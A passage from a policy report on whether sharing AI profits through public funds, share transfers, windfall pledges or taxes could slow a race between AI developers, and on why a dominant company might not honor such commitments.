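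Some of this sharing exists already. Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, so it would gain something if either beat Google. But cross-ownership slows a race only if managers act in the interests of their investors, and a chief executive who wants to win may not. Cross-ownership can also weaken ordinary competition over price and quality. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a fund with large, actively managed stakes in several AI companies could face antitrust scrutiny. They add that American companies might challenge a compulsory transfer of shares to the government as a taking of property that requires compensation.

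Support for public ownership has grown in 2026, but the plans remain proposals. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, announced the bill on June 18, but Congress has not passed it. In July, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a survey that asked about transferring half of the companies' stock to a public fund. Vice President JD Vance said Trump also supports giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware.

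OpenAI has suggested a voluntary contribution of 1% to 5% of a company's shares, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*. A contribution that small would barely change the reward for winning. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If he is right, the fund could help developers keep racing.

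In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne also called for a national fund in August (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026). The Windfall Trust grew out of the same set of ideas as the clause. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes it as a body that would hold donated AI profits on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. For now, the trust mainly develops policy ideas for governments (Windfall Trust, *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*). A worldwide dividend would be the hardest of these plans to carry out, but it is the only one that would give people in every competing country a share of the profits.

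### Whether the winner would pay

Sharing the prize can make a race safer only if companies believe the winner will hand over the money. In the example with a lead of 0.2, suppose the winner had promised half of the prize to causes that everyone valued fully. By this report's calculation, the leader's safety level would rise to 0.50 if the companies were certain the winner would pay, but only to 0.33 if they thought there was a 50% chance.

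There is good reason to doubt that a company would honor a pledge to pay out trillions of dollars. A company that owed that much would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might use its money and technology to win every lawsuit, find unanticipated loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. A tax is easier to enforce than a pledge because a government has tax inspectors, courts and police. But a company that could intimidate judges could probably also intimidate a tax authority, or persuade lawmakers to cut the tax before it came due.

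O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several defenses. The contract could require the company to pay the other side's legal costs, and could give the people who distribute the money access to any AI the company might use against them in court. They also propose small payments at lower profits, so that the company would be used to paying before the sums became large.

Taking shares now, as Senator Sanders proposes, would avoid having to collect the money later. The public would already own half of the winning company, which couldn't avoid sharing its profits by moving them abroad. But shares are valuable only while courts enforce shareholders' rights. If a company became strong enough to ignore the law, it could refuse to pay dividends as easily as taxes.

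The case for sharing the revenue is weaker when developers expect the winner to gain control over governments, which may be when the danger is greatest. Those developers have little reason to trust that a tax or dividend would be paid, and they may race hardest of all. A promise to share is more believable to developers that expect the winner only to earn a lot of money.
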